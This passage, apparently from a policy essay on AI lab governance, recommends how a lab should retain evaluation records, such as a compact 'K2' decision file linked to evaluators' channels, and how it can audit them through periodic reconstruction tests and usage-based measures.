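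Keeping only a selection of records would be worse, because the people who choose them may overlook an important warning or have a reason to leave it out. So the lab should follow the retention schedule and keep the full channels for two years and the much smaller decision file for at least ten.

The small file can also make the large archive easier to use. Buckingham Shum and colleagues describe an extension of Compendium, developed for NASA mission planning, that linked a map of a meeting's arguments to the video of the meeting. Clicking on an argument played the video from shortly before someone added it to the map. Similarly, an entry in the K2 file could link to the relevant point in the evaluators' channel. The lab must also copy the surrounding messages into the file, because the link will stop working after two years.

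The European Code lets a lab wait until the AI Office asks before compiling its account of key decisions. This seems like even less work, since officials may never ask about most of them. But if they asked about K2 three years later, the messages in the channel would be gone and Park might have left the company.

### How to tell whether it works

The best way to test the records is to use them. Every three months, the lab could randomly pick a few decisions that are at least six months old and give the files to someone who had no part in them. That person would try to find out what the lab decided, who decided it, on what evidence, against which objections, and whether the lab met any conditions attached to the decision. The lab would time the search and then ask the people who took part in the decision what the reader got wrong or missed.

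A reasonable first target might be for a reader to answer questions about each decision within one hour. The answers must also be correct, since a reader can quickly find that a score was "below threshold" in a neat but misleading file.

A few checks can reveal a bad record-keeping system but can't prove that one is good. It's encouraging if readers reconstruct ten out of ten decisions correctly, but a system that failed 26% of the time would still produce that result about one time in 20. The lab should therefore combine its results over several quarters. It should also look separately at overrides and late changes to tests, since a random sample may contain none.

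The lab can also find where the system is failing by comparing the triggers its software detected with the entries people wrote, and by measuring how long each entry took to appear. If most entries appear after the decision, people are treating the record as paperwork to finish after the real work. The lab should ask a few evaluators to time themselves during each release. If record-keeping takes 4% of their hours instead of 0.3%, the lab should remove fields or triggers before people start to avoid the system.

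It would be more useful to count how often evaluators open old entries without being told to than to count entries or gaps. If Park and Ellis consult the K2 file when they plan the next model's tests, the time they spent writing it is helping them with later work. The number of entries is a poor target because evaluators can write dozens of trivial ones to meet it. The number of gaps is not much better, since a records officer who never looks for gaps will report none.
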